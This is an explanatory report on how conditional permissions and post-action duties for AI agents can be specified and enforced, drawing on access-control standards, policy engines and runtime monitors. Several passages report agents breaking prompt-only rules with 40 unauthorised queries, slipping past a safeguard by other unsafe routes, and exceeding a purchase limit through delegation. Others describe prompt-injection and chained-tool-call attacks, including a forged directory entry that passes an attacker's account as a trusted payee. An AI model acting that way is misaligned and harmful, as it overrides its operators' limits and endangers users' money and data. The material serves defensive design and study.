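# Specifying and enforcing conditional permissions for autonomous AI agents

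## Permissions, conditions and duties in one example

A conditional permission is a rule that lets someone act only if something else holds. A nurse may open a patient's file if the patient is on the nurse's ward. A clerk may pay an urgent invoice if a manager countersigns it within the week. Access control, the branch of computer security that governs who may do what to which resource, has long handled rules like the nurse's, where the system can answer yes or no from the facts it has. The clerk's rule is harder because the countersignature doesn't exist yet when the clerk pays. In *Provisions and Obligations in Policy Management and Security Applications*, Bettini, Jajodia and colleagues (2002) argued that a yes or no was no longer enough for many applications, and built a logic for policies that also call for actions before or after the decision.

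The problem has come back with AI agents, which here means systems built on a language model that choose and carry out steps towards a goal by calling tools. A tool call is a structured request to an outside program, such as "install package X on host 12". A language model might not follow a rule in its instructions, so many engineers now put the rule in separate software between the agent and its tools.

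In the running example, an agent may install software on a managed host if it notifies the company's chief information security officer within 60 seconds. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) gives the original version in a policy language called Rei. In that version, installing the software creates a duty to notify the officer, but there is no deadline. The 60-second limit comes from another example in the paper, in which a compliance officer who reads a regulated dataset must log the access within that time, and it fits here too.

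### One request, there and back

Suppose the agent issues its install call at second 0. An enforcement point, the component that lets a tool call through or blocks it, intercepts the call before it reaches the installer. The enforcement point sends a request to a decision point, which evaluates the policy and returns a decision for the enforcement point to carry out. OASIS, an industry standards body, defines both terms in its specification *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017).

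Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale (2026), in *Authorization API 1.0*, fixed a common format for the messages between the two components. A request names a subject, an action and a resource, with an optional context for things like the time of day. For the install call it could look like this:

```
{
  "subject":  {"type": "agent", "id": "ops-agent"},
  "action":   {"name": "install", "properties": {"package": "X"}},
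  "resource": {"type": "host", "id": "host-12"}
}
```

*AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026) is a draft standard for mapping tool calls to those fields. It covers tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools. In the worked example in OpenID's *Getting Cozy with COAZ*, the subject is the human user whose access token comes with the call, and the agent's identity goes in the context field. That is sensible for looking up a customer record, but for the install rule it leaves open whether the user or the agent owes the notice.

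The decision point may need more facts, such as whether host 12 counts as managed, and it fetches those from other systems before it answers. In the Authorization API, the answer is true or false. Bucci and Lu's *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, says the enforcement point should refuse if it receives no answer, even during a network outage.

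An answer of "true" isn't enough for the install rule, because the reply must also include the duty to notify. Gazitt and colleagues allow the reply to include "obligations" in an optional context field, but they leave the meaning of that field to each implementation. An enforcement point that doesn't understand the field may either reject the decision or go ahead. Two components can therefore both follow the standard and still let the installer run with no system recording that someone must send a notice.

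OASIS chose a stricter rule for XACML, under which the enforcement point must deny access unless it understands and can fulfil every attached obligation. However, the OASIS sequence has the enforcement point fulfil the obligations before opening access. If the example followed this sequence literally, the security officer would hear about an installation that hasn't happened yet and might still fail.

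### Three kinds of condition

Requiring the notice before the installation gives a different rule that is much easier to enforce. The agent may install if it has already notified the security officer. This is a precondition, something that must already be true or done when the agent requests the action. The system can check at second 0 whether the notice is in the log. Bettini and colleagues point out that if a precondition is unmet, the system can tell the requester what is missing, so the agent could send the notice and ask again.

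An ongoing condition must stay true while the action or the access lasts. In a variant of the example, the agent may install as long as the host's security status stays normal. *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (Park and Sandhu, 2004) lists security status (normal, high alert, under attack) among the conditions a system might check, and its model allows the check to continue during access. If the status changes to high alert 20 seconds into a 40-second installation, the permission lapses immediately, and something has to stop the installer.

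The original rule contains a post-action duty, which is something the agent must do after a permitted action, usually by a deadline. Bettini and colleagues illustrate this with a loan. The borrower gets the money by promising to repay it on a schedule, and the lender's system must then monitor the payments and respond if any are missed.

The post-action duty is hard to enforce mostly because of timing. An enforcement point can allow or block a call, and it has already allowed this one by the time the notice is due. It can still block the agent's next call, but that won't uninstall package X.

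### Three readings of one sentence

The rule "The agent may install if it notifies the security officer within 60 seconds" has at least three meanings, which lead to different verdicts on the same events. The verdicts differ when an agent installs the package at second 0 and has sent nothing by second 60. They also differ when the agent cannot notify anyone because it has no email tool, messaging tool or access to the ticket system.

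On the acceptance reading, the agent must accept the duty before it acts. Joshi and colleagues word their rule this way, but the idea long predates AI agents. In the logic of Bettini and colleagues, a permission follows once the required prior actions are done and the requester has accepted the later ones. *Distributed Usage Control* (Pretschner, Hilty and Basin, 2006) applies the same principle to the release of personal data. The recipient gets a copy only after committing to the duties and agreeing to possible penalties.

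If the agent that stays silent accepted the duty before second 0, the installation was authorised and remains so, but the agent breaks its promise at second 60. If it never accepted, the installation was unauthorised from the start, and even a notice at second 5 wouldn't change that. The agent with no means of notifying is a harder case because the result depends on what counts as acceptance. If a bare "yes" is enough, the agent can accept and install even though it is certain to break its promise. If acceptance only counts from a party that can perform the duty, the request fails at second 0. The XACML rule follows the second approach, although it places the duty on the enforcement point, not the agent.

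(A "yes" from a language model is a strange sort of promise anyway. Pretschner and colleagues concede that some duties can be neither controlled nor observed, and that for these the data's provider can only obtain a commitment, perhaps send a reminder, and trust the other side.)

The outcome reading is stricter. An installation at time *t* is authorised exactly when a notice in fact goes out between *t* and *t* + 60 seconds. For the silent agent, the status of the installation stays open until second 60, when it becomes settled that the agent never had permission, even at second 0. A decision point can't apply this rule when the request arrives, because the answer depends on whether a notice goes out later. Granting the request risks authorising an installation that turns out to be forbidden, while denying every request avoids that risk but prevents all installations. The agent with no means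 of notifying is easier to handle. No notice can follow, so the decision point can deny its request at second 0, provided it has an accurate list of what the agent can do.

On the last reading, the separate-duty reading, the agent may install unconditionally, and installing creates a new duty to notify. Kagal's *Rei Ontology Specifications, Ver 2.0* defines attached duties this way, with the duty becoming active only after someone exercises the permission. The silent agent therefore did nothing wrong by installing. It committed a breach at second 60, and any penalty is for failing to notify. The agent with no means of notifying may also install, but it then has a duty it can't fulfil. Unless a dispensation applies (a rule that releases someone from a duty in stated circumstances), its breach is certain from second 0 and nothing in the rule prevents it. A policy author who wants to prevent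 it has to add a precondition, such as a working channel to the security officer.

A third agent never accepts any duty, installs at second 0 and sends the notice at second 30. Its installation was unauthorised under the acceptance reading, but it complied fully under the other two. The choice of reading also affects the clean-up. Under the outcome reading, a company that removes all unauthorised software would remove package X from the silent agent's host at second 60, but under the separate-duty reading it would leave the package in place and have someone chase the missing notice.

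These readings are easy to confuse. Joshi and colleagues describe a permission that depends on the agent accepting the duty. But in the steps they give for their prototype, AgenticRei, the software permits the installation and then sends the agent the duty along with the tool's result. The agent has no opportunity to refuse, so in practice the prototype follows the separate-duty reading.

### Words that clash

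Inconsistent use of the word "provision" adds to the difficulty. Bettini and colleagues use it for something that must be true or done before the decision, and Pretschner and colleagues use it for requirements about the past and present. In Rei, a provision is the duty attached to a permission, and it starts after the action. So "the permission has a notification provision" means notice before the installation under the first two definitions and notice after it in Rei.

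"Obligation" is used even less consistently. Bettini and colleagues and Pretschner and colleagues use it for requirements about the future, and Pretschner and colleagues include prohibitions, such as not storing data for more than 30 days. Park and Sandhu use it for things a person must do before or during access, such as filling in a form before reading a company's white paper. They leave later duties, such as a library subscriber's monthly report, outside their core model, so the 60-second notice would fall outside it too. OASIS uses the word for an operation for the enforcement point to perform. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a test called ObligationBench, uses it for any required safety step that the agent has left undone, whether or not a written rule mentions it. An example is deleting a temporary copy of a secret key.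 Under that definition, a duty stops being an obligation once the agent performs it.

"Notice" is ambiguous too. In a draft of XACML 4.0, OASIS uses the word for information sent to the enforcement point with a decision, which is unrelated to notifying a security officer. "Precondition", "ongoing condition" and "post-action duty" are clumsier terms, but they make clear when each requirement must be met.

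### Why agents strain these rules

Most of this theory was developed for people and conventional programs. Zhou and Zhang (2026) explain in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that the user typically gives an agent a goal and the agent works out the operations as it goes, so the plan is often incomplete when the authority is granted. An agent repairing a service might install a package, or it might download a program and run it directly, which has much the same effect but may not match the word "install" in any rule. Agents also act fast enough that one making a call every two seconds will have made thirty by the deadline, and some of those may depend on the new software. If the agent delegates the installation to a second agent, the rule doesn't specify which of them must give notice, and each may leave it to the other. Delegation can also let agents exceed a limit. In Zhou and Zhang's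 example, a task allows one purchase, the agent delegates it to two purchasing agents with a limit of one item each, and the task ends with two items. They also note that a call can time out with its outcome unknown, in which case it isn't clear whether a duty to notify has arisen. A human employee could stop and ask in any of these situations. Bucci and Lu doubt that automated systems have this kind of judgment, and conclude that the scope and conditions of an agent's authority need much more explicit wording than a person's would.

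### Six views on enforcement

Proposals for enforcing conditional permissions on agents fall into six broad views.

- Check everything before the action, so that the enforcement point never lets a call through on the strength of a promise.
- Keep re-deciding the permission while the action runs, and withdraw it as soon as a condition fails.
- Write the duty into the policy as a rule of its own, attached to the permission, with a deadline and any dispensations.
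- Have trusted software send the notice, so that nothing depends on the agent remembering to do it.
- Let the action go ahead, run a monitor over the trace (the ordered record of what the agent did and what resulted), and answer any breach with a repair or a penalty.
- Give the trace to a guard model, a language model that judges whether another agent's behaviour is safe, and let it work out what the agent still owes.

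## Checking every condition before the action

Under the strictest of these views, an enforcement point relies only on conditions that the system can verify when the request arrives. If the security officer must be notified of an installation, the notice has to be in the log before the install call goes through. A rule that relies on a promise to do something after the action can't be verified at that point, so the policy author has to rewrite it or drop it.

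Because the installer hasn't run, a denial leaves no copy of package X to remove and no missing notice to follow up on. The decision point relies on the log, not the agent's word, so the check works even if the agent lies or forgets to send the notice. An agent that can't notify anyone is never allowed to install the package.

Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, tested how much a system improves when it no longer relies on the agent to follow the rules. Their agent worked through procurement projects in which some steps had to wait for others, the user cancelled steps along the way, and the agent was allowed to repeat a finished step only on an explicit order. Given only the conversation, Qwen3-235B (an open-weight model, run without step-by-step reasoning) completed 38% of the projects without a mistake. An accurate checklist in every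 turn raised that to 55%, and a direct instruction in every turn raised it to 84%. It reached 98% when the researchers added a gate that refused cancelled steps, unauthorised repeats and steps with unmet prerequisites. The gate counted a step as finished only if it had a receipt from the execution, whatever the agent claimed. When the model reasoned before each turn, however, the gate was no longer significantly better than the instructions.

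Even a perfect gate can't prevent every error. For example, it can't prevent omissions, because it can only block wrong steps, not make the agent take the right ones.

### What a halting monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000) proved that limit in *Enforceable Security Policies* for monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls, operating-system access checks, and enforcement points that can only allow or block all work this way. Such a monitor has a record of the run so far, but no information about what the program will do next or might have done instead.

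Schneider derived three requirements for any rule that such a monitor can enforce. The monitor must be able to judge each run on its own, without comparing it with other possible runs. If a partial run breaks the rule, every continuation of it must break the rule too, because the program might stop at any moment and leave the partial run as the whole run. And every violation must show up after a finite number of steps. Rules that meet these requirements are safety properties, which stipulate that some bad thing never happens. Formally, a set of runs Γ is a safety property if, for every run σ,

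σ ∉ Γ ⇒ ∃*i* ∀τ: σ[..*i*]τ ∉ Γ

where σ[..*i*] is the first *i* steps of σ and τ is any continuation. Every bad run has a point of no return, after which nothing the program does can make it good. A monitor that can only halt a run can enforce safety properties and nothing else.

"No installation without an earlier notice" is a safety property because a violation becomes final at the install call, and a monitor can stop the run just before it. This isn't true of the rule "A notice must follow every installation". A run that ends straight after the installation breaks that rule, but adding a notice to the same run would satisfy it, so the violation never becomes final. Schneider gives the example of a customer who pays for a service. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except providing the service, but the seller can still do nothing.

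Adding a deadline changes the rule's classification but doesn't make it enforceable. If the notice must follow within 60 seconds, missing the deadline is irreversible, so the rule is a safety property. To enforce it, the monitor would have to halt the run before the 60 seconds are up, but halting the agent doesn't stop the clock. (Schneider makes this argument about a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource.) The monitor can enforce a limit counted in steps. If the agent may make at most ten more tool calls before it notifies the officer, the monitor can block the eleventh. But an agent that stops after three calls without notifying the officer has also complied.

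A stricter rule might seem to solve the problem, since a monitor that enforces a strict rule also enforces any looser rule that follows from it. The trouble is how strict the rule would have to be. Suppose a halting monitor allows even one installation. The agent can stop right after it, and then no notice follows. So the only way for such a monitor to guarantee a later notice is to forbid installing altogether. "Notify, then install" is therefore a replacement for the original rule and not a stronger version of it. (The argument doesn't cover monitors that can also insert actions, a model that Basin and colleagues (2012) credit to Ligatti and others.)

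### Allow and deny in current tools

Cedar, a policy language from Amazon, fits the check-first view closely. Its rules have two possible effects, permit and forbid. A request fails unless at least one permit rule matches it, and a single matching forbid rule overrides any number of permits. With the notice as a precondition, the install rule could look like this:

```
permit (
    principal == Agent::"ops-agent",
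    action == Action::"install",
    resource
)
when { context.noticeLogged };
```

The application that calls Cedar has to supply the value of `noticeLogged`, for instance by searching the log.

Cedar 4.5 can't return a duty as part of a decision. According to the Cedar glossary, a response consists of Allow or Deny and a list of the policies behind it. Cedar's *Struct Response* page, which documents the same object for Rust programmers, adds only errors. A policy author can work around this by putting an annotation above a rule, such as `@duty("notify within 60 seconds")`. According to the Cedar documentation, annotations have no effect on evaluation, but applications can read them. An application could look up the policy behind an Allow, find the annotation and arrange the notice, but the decision would still be Allow if the application ignored the annotation.

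Open Policy Agent, a policy engine with its own language called Rego, is more flexible. According to its documentation, its decisions can go beyond yes or no, so a Rego policy can return "allow" together with a list of duties. But the engine only makes decisions, and the software that requested one has to act on it. The Authorization API's optional field for obligations has much the same limitation.

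*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) applies allow-or-forbid rules directly to an agent's tool calls. Each rule names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments, and specifies a fallback for calls that the rule blocks. The fallback can end the run, ask the user what to do or, by default, return a message that gives the reason. In the paper's running example, a rule blocks the agent's email, and the agent reads the returned message and goes on to finish its legitimate task. A rule of this form could limit the agent to certain packages on certain hosts, but it couldn't check whether notice had been given earlier, because its conditions cover only the arguments of the current call.

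For that, the decision point needs a history. FORGE, the system that Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) present in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, records messages, tool calls and results in a graph whose links show which events may have influenced which. Before each action, it evaluates rules in Datalog, a logic language from database research. The install rule would take one line:

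```
Deny(a) :- Install(a), not NoticeSent(a).
```

This denies any installation action *a* with no notice on record. In one of the paper's case studies, a coding agent can't push its code until security scans have covered every recent edit, so a scan from before the latest edit doesn't count.

In another case study, a team of agents answering questions about drug safety needed a supervisor's approval before querying drug labels held by the US Food and Drug Administration. When the rule was only in the prompt, they made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials. With FORGE in place they made none, and all 15 answers were still correct. The blocked agents read the denial message, obtained approval and tried again, which lengthened the average trial from 59 to 67 seconds. This is about the best case for checking first, because the agents could easily get the missing approval.

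Denying an unsafe action doesn't always lead to a good outcome, though. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment on agents that carry out customer transactions. The safeguard stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but the agents got round it by other unsafe routes. In most settings, fewer than one task in twenty ended with the right result and no violation. This finding comes from a single study, which Dantas and colleagues want to see replicated. On a successor to the same benchmark, Palumbo and colleagues found that enforcement raised success on airline tasks from 74.7% to 81.5%. The rules and models differed, so the results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that how useful a denial is depends on whether the agent has a permitted way to continue.

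FORGE's guarantee also holds only if the system intercepts every relevant action before it takes effect and feeds accurate facts to the rules. For example, FORGE cannot enforce its rules on an agent that writes directly to a network socket.

FORGE can require that an event happened before an action, but not that a follow-up happens after it. Palumbo and colleagues note that their language has no built-in notion of time, and they leave time-bounded obligations to future work. A policy author could track timestamps by hand, but FORGE gives verdicts only on actions the agent is about to take. If the agent never sent a required notice, such a rule could at most deny a later call.

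### Turning the notice into a precondition

The usual way to fit the install rule into these tools is to reverse the order, so that "install, then notify" becomes "notify, then install". The security officer then can't learn from the notice whether the installation worked, how long it took or which version ended up on the host. If the notice reads "package X is now on host 12", it is false when the agent sends it. It stays false if the installation fails or the agent changes its plan, and the officer's records then list software that isn't there.

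The agent can avoid the false statement by writing a notice of intent, which says that it intends to install package X on host 12 and gives a request number. If the agent does intend this, the notice is true whatever happens next. The decision point should then check that the notice is recent and that its package, host and request number match the install call. It should also mark the notice as used, or the same notice could cover several installations.

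Whether this is good enough depends on why the company wanted the notice. If the officer needs a chance to object, a notice of intent is better than the original rule, assuming the agent has to wait a little, because it arrives while the officer can still stop the action. If the officer keeps an inventory of installed software, it's worse, because the officer needs to know what was actually installed.

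The company can recover some of the results by having the enforcement point block every call after an installation until the agent reports the outcome. This is Schneider's count in steps with the limit set to zero, so a halting monitor can enforce it. But if the installation is the agent's last planned action in the session, blocking other calls has no effect, and the report may never come.

### Prior approval on recorded attacks

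A precondition can also be someone's approval. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested rules of this type on recorded agent runs, without running any agents. Most of the runs came from two public test sets. AgentDojo includes runs without an attack and runs in which an attacker plants instructions in data that the agent reads, such as an email. STAC has 483 attacks, each a chain of tool calls that look innocent individually but end in harm.

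The researchers wrote five rules, one for each type of risky action: deleting or cancelling things, switching off protections, moving money, sending data out, and operating or configuring a system, which includes installing software. Each rule requires an approval earlier in the run. In the temporal logic they used, the rule for deletions is

□ ∀*a*. (destructive(*a*) → ⧫ approved(*a*))

which means that at every point in the run, if an action *a* is destructive, an approval must have come before it. A script sorted the tool calls into types by looking for keywords in their names, and a monitor replayed each run against the rules.

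The rules flagged 347 of the 483 STAC attacks (71.8%). On AgentDojo runs by OpenAI's GPT-4o, they flagged 1,354 of the 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) and 36 of the 123 harmless runs (29.3%). In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call. In another 17.7%, a rule fired at that call, which would still be early enough for a gate to block it.

These numbers are weak evidence of the value of approvals, because the recordings contain almost none. The AgentDojo runs have none, and a search of tool names found approvals in only six STAC runs. The rules therefore fired on nearly every action of a risky type, and Kekatos and colleagues admit that a list of keywords would have given the same results on AgentDojo. Harmless tasks also involve paying bills and sending email, so on AgentDojo's banking tasks the rules flagged 79.2% of the harmless runs as well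 as 97.4% of the successful attacks.

Even when the script found an approval, the approval could be worthless. In one STAC run, the agent searches a database, reads a record, calls a tool named `confirm_for_deletion` and then deletes something. The script counted that call as an approval, so the rule didn't fire, even though every run in STAC is an attack.

A useful rule has to tie the approval to a specific object. Before an agent installs package X on host 12, the rule should check for approval of that package on that host, since an earlier approval may have been for package Y on a test machine. Kekatos and colleagues had no approvals in their data, so they tested a closely related rule instead. An agent might read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money in both a harmless banking run and an attack. The harmless run pays a supplier who appears in the transaction history, while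 the attack sends money to an account number that appears only in an email. A rule that checks the payee can distinguish the two runs, but a rule about transfers in general can't. They wrote a similar rule for email, which applies only if the recipient doesn't appear in the user's directory or contacts.

| Rule fires on | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any unapproved financial action (banking) | 79.2% | 44.0% |
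| Transfer to an unknown payee (banking) | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Any unapproved sending of data (office tasks) | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Email to an unknown recipient (office tasks) | 39.2% | 10.9% |

The banking rule lowered detection by about nine percentage points and cut false alarms nearly in half. The GPT-4o figures come from only 25 harmless banking runs. But the pattern held in 700 such runs pooled across models, where the payee rule removed 75 false alarms.

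Specific rules also depend on records that an attacker can't write to. When the researchers planted one line formatted like a directory entry, the attacker's account passed as a known payee in 94% of the banking runs that the rule had flagged. They fixed this by trusting a payee only if the name came back from a lookup the agent itself had made, and detection stayed the same. The install rule has the same weakness if the agent, or someone who hijacks it, can write directly to the notice log.

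The same logic can limit how old a precondition may be. A monitor for the notice of intent would fire on

install(*p*, *h*) ∧ ¬ ⧫[0,60] intent(*p*, *h*)

that is, on any installation of package *p* on host *h* without a matching notice in the previous 60 seconds. The test sets have no timestamps, so Kekatos and colleagues tried timed rules only on logs they had written themselves. There the monitor allowed a data export 12 hours after the user's consent and flagged the same export after 48 hours, as the rule required. This confirms that the logic can express such limits, but not that they would catch attacks in practice.

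### Duties that arise only afterwards

Some duties can't be made preconditions because they don't exist until the action is over. If an installation fails halfway, someone has to remove the pieces. If an export turns out to include customer records, someone has to report how many. A notice of intent can't include the failure or the number of records. Delays cause a related problem. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a queued message becomes invalid because someone withdraws the approval before it goes out. They conclude that checking only the initiating call can't handle such cases.

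A defender of checking first can reply that the agent shouldn't take such actions on its own authority. The enforcement point should hold the call and ask a person, whose approval becomes one more precondition. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for this that sits between agents and tools and can permit, deny or defer a call. It uses Cedar for the permit-or-forbid decision and annotations for the rest, so the workaround for duties has a working precedent. When the system defers a call, it stores a snapshot and sends nothing to the tool. If no decision arrives in time, it denies the call. The agent must not be able to read the channel that carries the decision or forge messages on it, and the approver can release the call but not rewrite it.

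Requiring approval means the company has a person who knows about the later duty in advance and can take responsibility for it, or can refuse if nobody is available to clean up. Someone still has to carry out the duty after the action is approved. Millstone and colleagues left lasting human approval out of their evaluation, so they have no figures on how well people handle these decisions and duties.

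Requests for approval make the agent wait. If every alarm in the replay study had become a request for approval, about three in ten harmless AgentDojo tasks would have stopped until someone answered. AgentDojo allows only one user message per run, at the start, so nobody would have been there to answer. In τ-bench, a customer-service test set in which the user stays in the conversation, Kekatos and colleagues found explicit permission before the agent changed anything in 52.5% of 1,980 runs. Approval is practical when a person is already taking part, but if an agent repairs servers overnight, package X could have to wait until morning.

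## Re-deciding permission while the action runs

A single check before an action relies on facts that were true when the action started. If an agent takes ten minutes to patch a server, those facts can change before it finishes, and a single check won't detect the change. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this "authorization decay" and gives the example of a call that is valid as a task's first step but may be invalid as its fiftieth. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) examined how eight production agents handle user consent, and showed on three agent systems that old consent remained exploitable after the circumstances behind it had changed. Matching each call more closely to what the user had approved reduced the exposure but didn't remove it.

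The second view on enforcement is that the system should re-decide permission while the agent acts. This suits long actions that the system can stop and whose conditions can change. The standard model is usage control, which Park and Sandhu developed with products such as metered e-books and music in mind.

### What a decision depends on

In usage control, a subject wants to exercise a right on an object. Here the subject is an agent, the right is patching and the object is a host. Subjects and objects have attributes, such as a role, a credit balance or a security label. Park and Sandhu let three kinds of requirement enter the decision:

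- Authorisations test the attributes of the subject and the object against the requested right.
- Obligations test whether someone has performed a required task, such as accepting a licence. That person may not be the requester. A parent may have to agree before a child joins a web community, for instance.
- Conditions test the surroundings, such as the time of day or the load on the system, and don't involve attributes at all.

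The system can test any of these before access, during access or both.

Attributes can also change through use. When a reader with prepaid credit opens an e-book, the system subtracts the price, and the lower balance affects what the reader can open next. Park and Sandhu call such attributes mutable, while only an administrator can change an immutable one. They label each version of the model with a digit for when the update happens: 0 for no update, 1 for before access, 2 for during and 3 for after. Three kinds of requirement, two decision times and four digits make 24 combinations, of which they keep 16. They drop six because conditions can't update attributes, and two because an update during access is of little use if the system never decides again during that access.

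### One "before" rule and one "during" rule

The simplest model with a decision before access is preA0, where "A" stands for authorisation:

allowed(*s*, *o*, *r*) ⇒ preA(ATT(*s*), ATT(*o*), *r*)

Here *s* is the subject, *o* is the object and *r* is the right. ATT(*s*) and ATT(*o*) are the attributes of *s* and *o*, and preA is a true-or-false test. The formula means that *s* is allowed to exercise *r* on *o* only if the test came out true. The arrow goes only one way, so passing the test is necessary but not sufficient, and a policy author can add further requirements. Most traditional access control, including access lists and roles, takes this form.

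The matching model with a decision during access, onA0, has two lines:

allowed(*s*, *o*, *r*) ⇒ true

stopped(*s*, *o*, *r*) ⇐ ¬onA(ATT(*s*), ATT(*o*), *r*)

The first line sets no requirements, so every request can start. In the second line, onA is the test that must stay true, ¬ means "not", and the left-pointing arrow means that the system must stop the access if the test fails. Park and Sandhu expect many policies to combine the two models. In their example, a system keeps checking whether someone has revoked a user's certificate, which only makes sense if the system also checked the certificate at the start.

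Suppose an agent may patch host 12 only while the host is isolated from the network. The combined rule is

allowed(agent, host-12, patch) ⇒ isolated(host-12)

stopped(agent, host-12, patch) ⇐ ¬isolated(host-12)

This treats isolation as an attribute of the host. A policy author could also treat it as a condition, meaning a fact about the network, and Park and Sandhu admit that the boundary between the two is fuzzy. But in their model, the subject can't directly control a condition. If the agent can reconnect the host, isolation doesn't qualify as a condition, and the policy author should know that the agent can end its own permission by accident.

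One subject's request can also end another subject's access. In Park and Sandhu's example, at most ten users may use an object at once, and when an eleventh asks, the system lets them in and stops one of the others. It could stop the user who started earliest, which requires recording the start time before each access. It could instead stop the user who has been idle longest, which requires updating idle times during access, or the user with the most total use, which requires adding the length of each access to the user's total after it ends.

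### The life of one access

*Formal Model and Policy Specification of Usage Control* (Zhang, Parisi-Presicce and colleagues, 2005) restated the model in temporal logic. At any moment, an access is in one of six states.

| State | How the access gets there | What the system can update |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | Nobody has made the request yet | Nothing |
| Requesting | The subject asks for access | Attributes that must change before a grant, such as a credit balance |
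| Denied | The system refuses | Attributes that record the refusal |
| Accessing | The system grants the request | Attributes that change with use, such as idle time |
| Revoked | The system withdraws the permission | The time and reason, for a later audit |
| Ended | The subject finishes | Total time used, or the amount owed |

Only the subject can start or end an access, while only the system can grant, deny or revoke one. The rule for revocation is

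□ (¬(*p*₁ ∧ … ∧ *p*ᵢ) ∧ state(*s*, *o*, *r*) = accessing → revokeaccess(*s*, *o*, *r*))

where *p*₁ to *p*ᵢ are the ongoing tests. At every point in the run, if any of the tests is false and the access is under way, the system revokes it.

Formalising the "before" rule also means choosing whether its tests must be true when the request arrives, when the system grants it, or throughout the time between. Zhang and colleagues chose the first option, which is the weakest, partly because an update before access can make a test false. For example, a reader with $10 of credit can afford a $10 book, but fails the test once the system has taken the money. The weakest option is risky for an agent whose calls wait in a queue, because the system could grant a request based on a test made several minutes earlier.

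Under the revocation rule, the system withdraws the permission the moment a test fails. Zhang and colleagues assume that every action happens instantly, but note that real systems can be slow or fail, and so need logs and recovery procedures.

### Seven seconds without permission

Real delays leave a gap in which the agent acts without permission. Suppose the system reads the isolation status of host 12 every 5 seconds and needs 2 seconds to stop the patch. It checks at seconds 0, 5, 10 and so on. Someone reconnects the host just after the check at second 10. The check at second 15 picks this up, and the patch stops at second 17. The agent has acted without permission for almost 7 seconds, which is the worst case:

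longest time without permission = time between checks + time to revoke = 5 + 2 = 7 seconds

In the best case the host reconnects just before a check, and the gap is 2 seconds. If it is equally likely to reconnect at any moment, the average gap is 4.5 seconds.

This calculation assumes that the status is up to date. If the monitoring system reports the status as it was 3 seconds earlier, the worst case grows to 10 seconds. The calculation also assumes that the host stays connected long enough for a check to detect the connection. If someone reconnects the host for 4 seconds between two checks and then isolates it again, the patch continues and the log shows unbroken isolation.

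An agent that makes a call every two seconds could fit four calls into the 7-second gap. The enforcement point can block them by rereading the status at each new call, so that only the action already running can continue during the gap. Checking every second would cut the worst case for that action to 3 seconds, but would require 600 checks in a ten-minute patch instead of 120. More frequent checks can't bring the gap below 2 seconds, because the action takes that long to stop.

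Frequent re-deciding works best for facts that a machine can look up. Software can read a status 600 times, far more often than a person can approve a patch. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that asking users too often leads to fatigue and to broad "remember my approval" grants, which bring back the stale permissions that repeated asking was meant to prevent.

Schneider's halting monitor can't prevent this violation, because the host's reconnection breaks the rule and the monitor doesn't control the network. The policy author could allow for the delay by requiring patching to stop within 7 seconds after isolation ends. A system with these timings can meet that rule if stopping never takes more than 2 seconds.

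If the company's software controls the isolation, it can also delay the reconnection. When it receives a request to reconnect host 12, it stops the patch first and reconnects the host 2 seconds later. This removes the gap for planned reconnections. The regular checks are still necessary because the isolation can also fail by itself, for example if a switch is faulty.

### Duties after access

None of this covers duties that fall due after the action, which Park and Sandhu call "global obligations". They leave these duties out of their core model because every decision in it concerns the current request. A payment due at the end of the month can't affect a decision to play a song today, only decisions on future requests. Zhang and colleagues also deferred these duties to an administrative model that they planned to develop.

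*A general obligation model and continuity* (Katt, Zhang and colleagues, 2008) extended how the model handles obligations. According to Hariri's *Extensible Model and Policy Engine for Usage Control and Policy-Based Governance* (2024), this extension lets the policy engine perform duties itself, such as sending a notification after the session ends. It treats these duties as trusted and requires the system to verify only untrusted ones. It also adds a state in which the system re-evaluates the rules after something changes during access.

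A year later, Katt, Hafner and Zhang (2009), in *A Usage Control Policy Specification with Petri Nets*, gave later duties a formal definition with a deadline and a consequence:

tobl = (*s*, *sa*, *oa*, *d*, *ea*, oblCheck)

After subject *s* performs the action *sa*, *s* must perform the duty *oa* within *d* units of time. The test oblCheck establishes whether that has happened, and *ea* is what the system does if it hasn't. For the install rule, the six entries could be

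(ops-agent, install, notify officer, 60 seconds, block further installs, notice in log)

In an example from Katt and colleagues, users who send messages through an organisation's network sockets must send the administrator a report within a week or lose access to the sockets. The penalty applies to future access, the only access that Park and Sandhu thought a later duty could affect. Katt and colleagues acknowledge that rules of this type don't restrict the original access. They gave the later duty a deadline, a test and a penalty, but a user who no longer needs the sockets has little reason to write the report.

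### Two agents and one purchase

Attributes that change through use become harder to manage when several agents share them, as with the two purchasing agents of Zhou and Zhang, which together bought one item too many. An obvious repair is to replace their separate limits with one shared counter, set to 1. That may still fail if the requests arrive close together:

1. Agent A asks to buy. The system reads the counter, finds 1 and approves.
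2. Agent B asks to buy. The system hasn't updated the counter yet, so it finds 1 again and approves.
3. The system lowers the counter for A and then for B, and both orders go through.

Each check was correct for the number it read. The temporal-logic version of usage control doesn't rule out this sequence, because Zhang and colleagues wrote its policies for one access at a time and left out interactions between simultaneous accesses.

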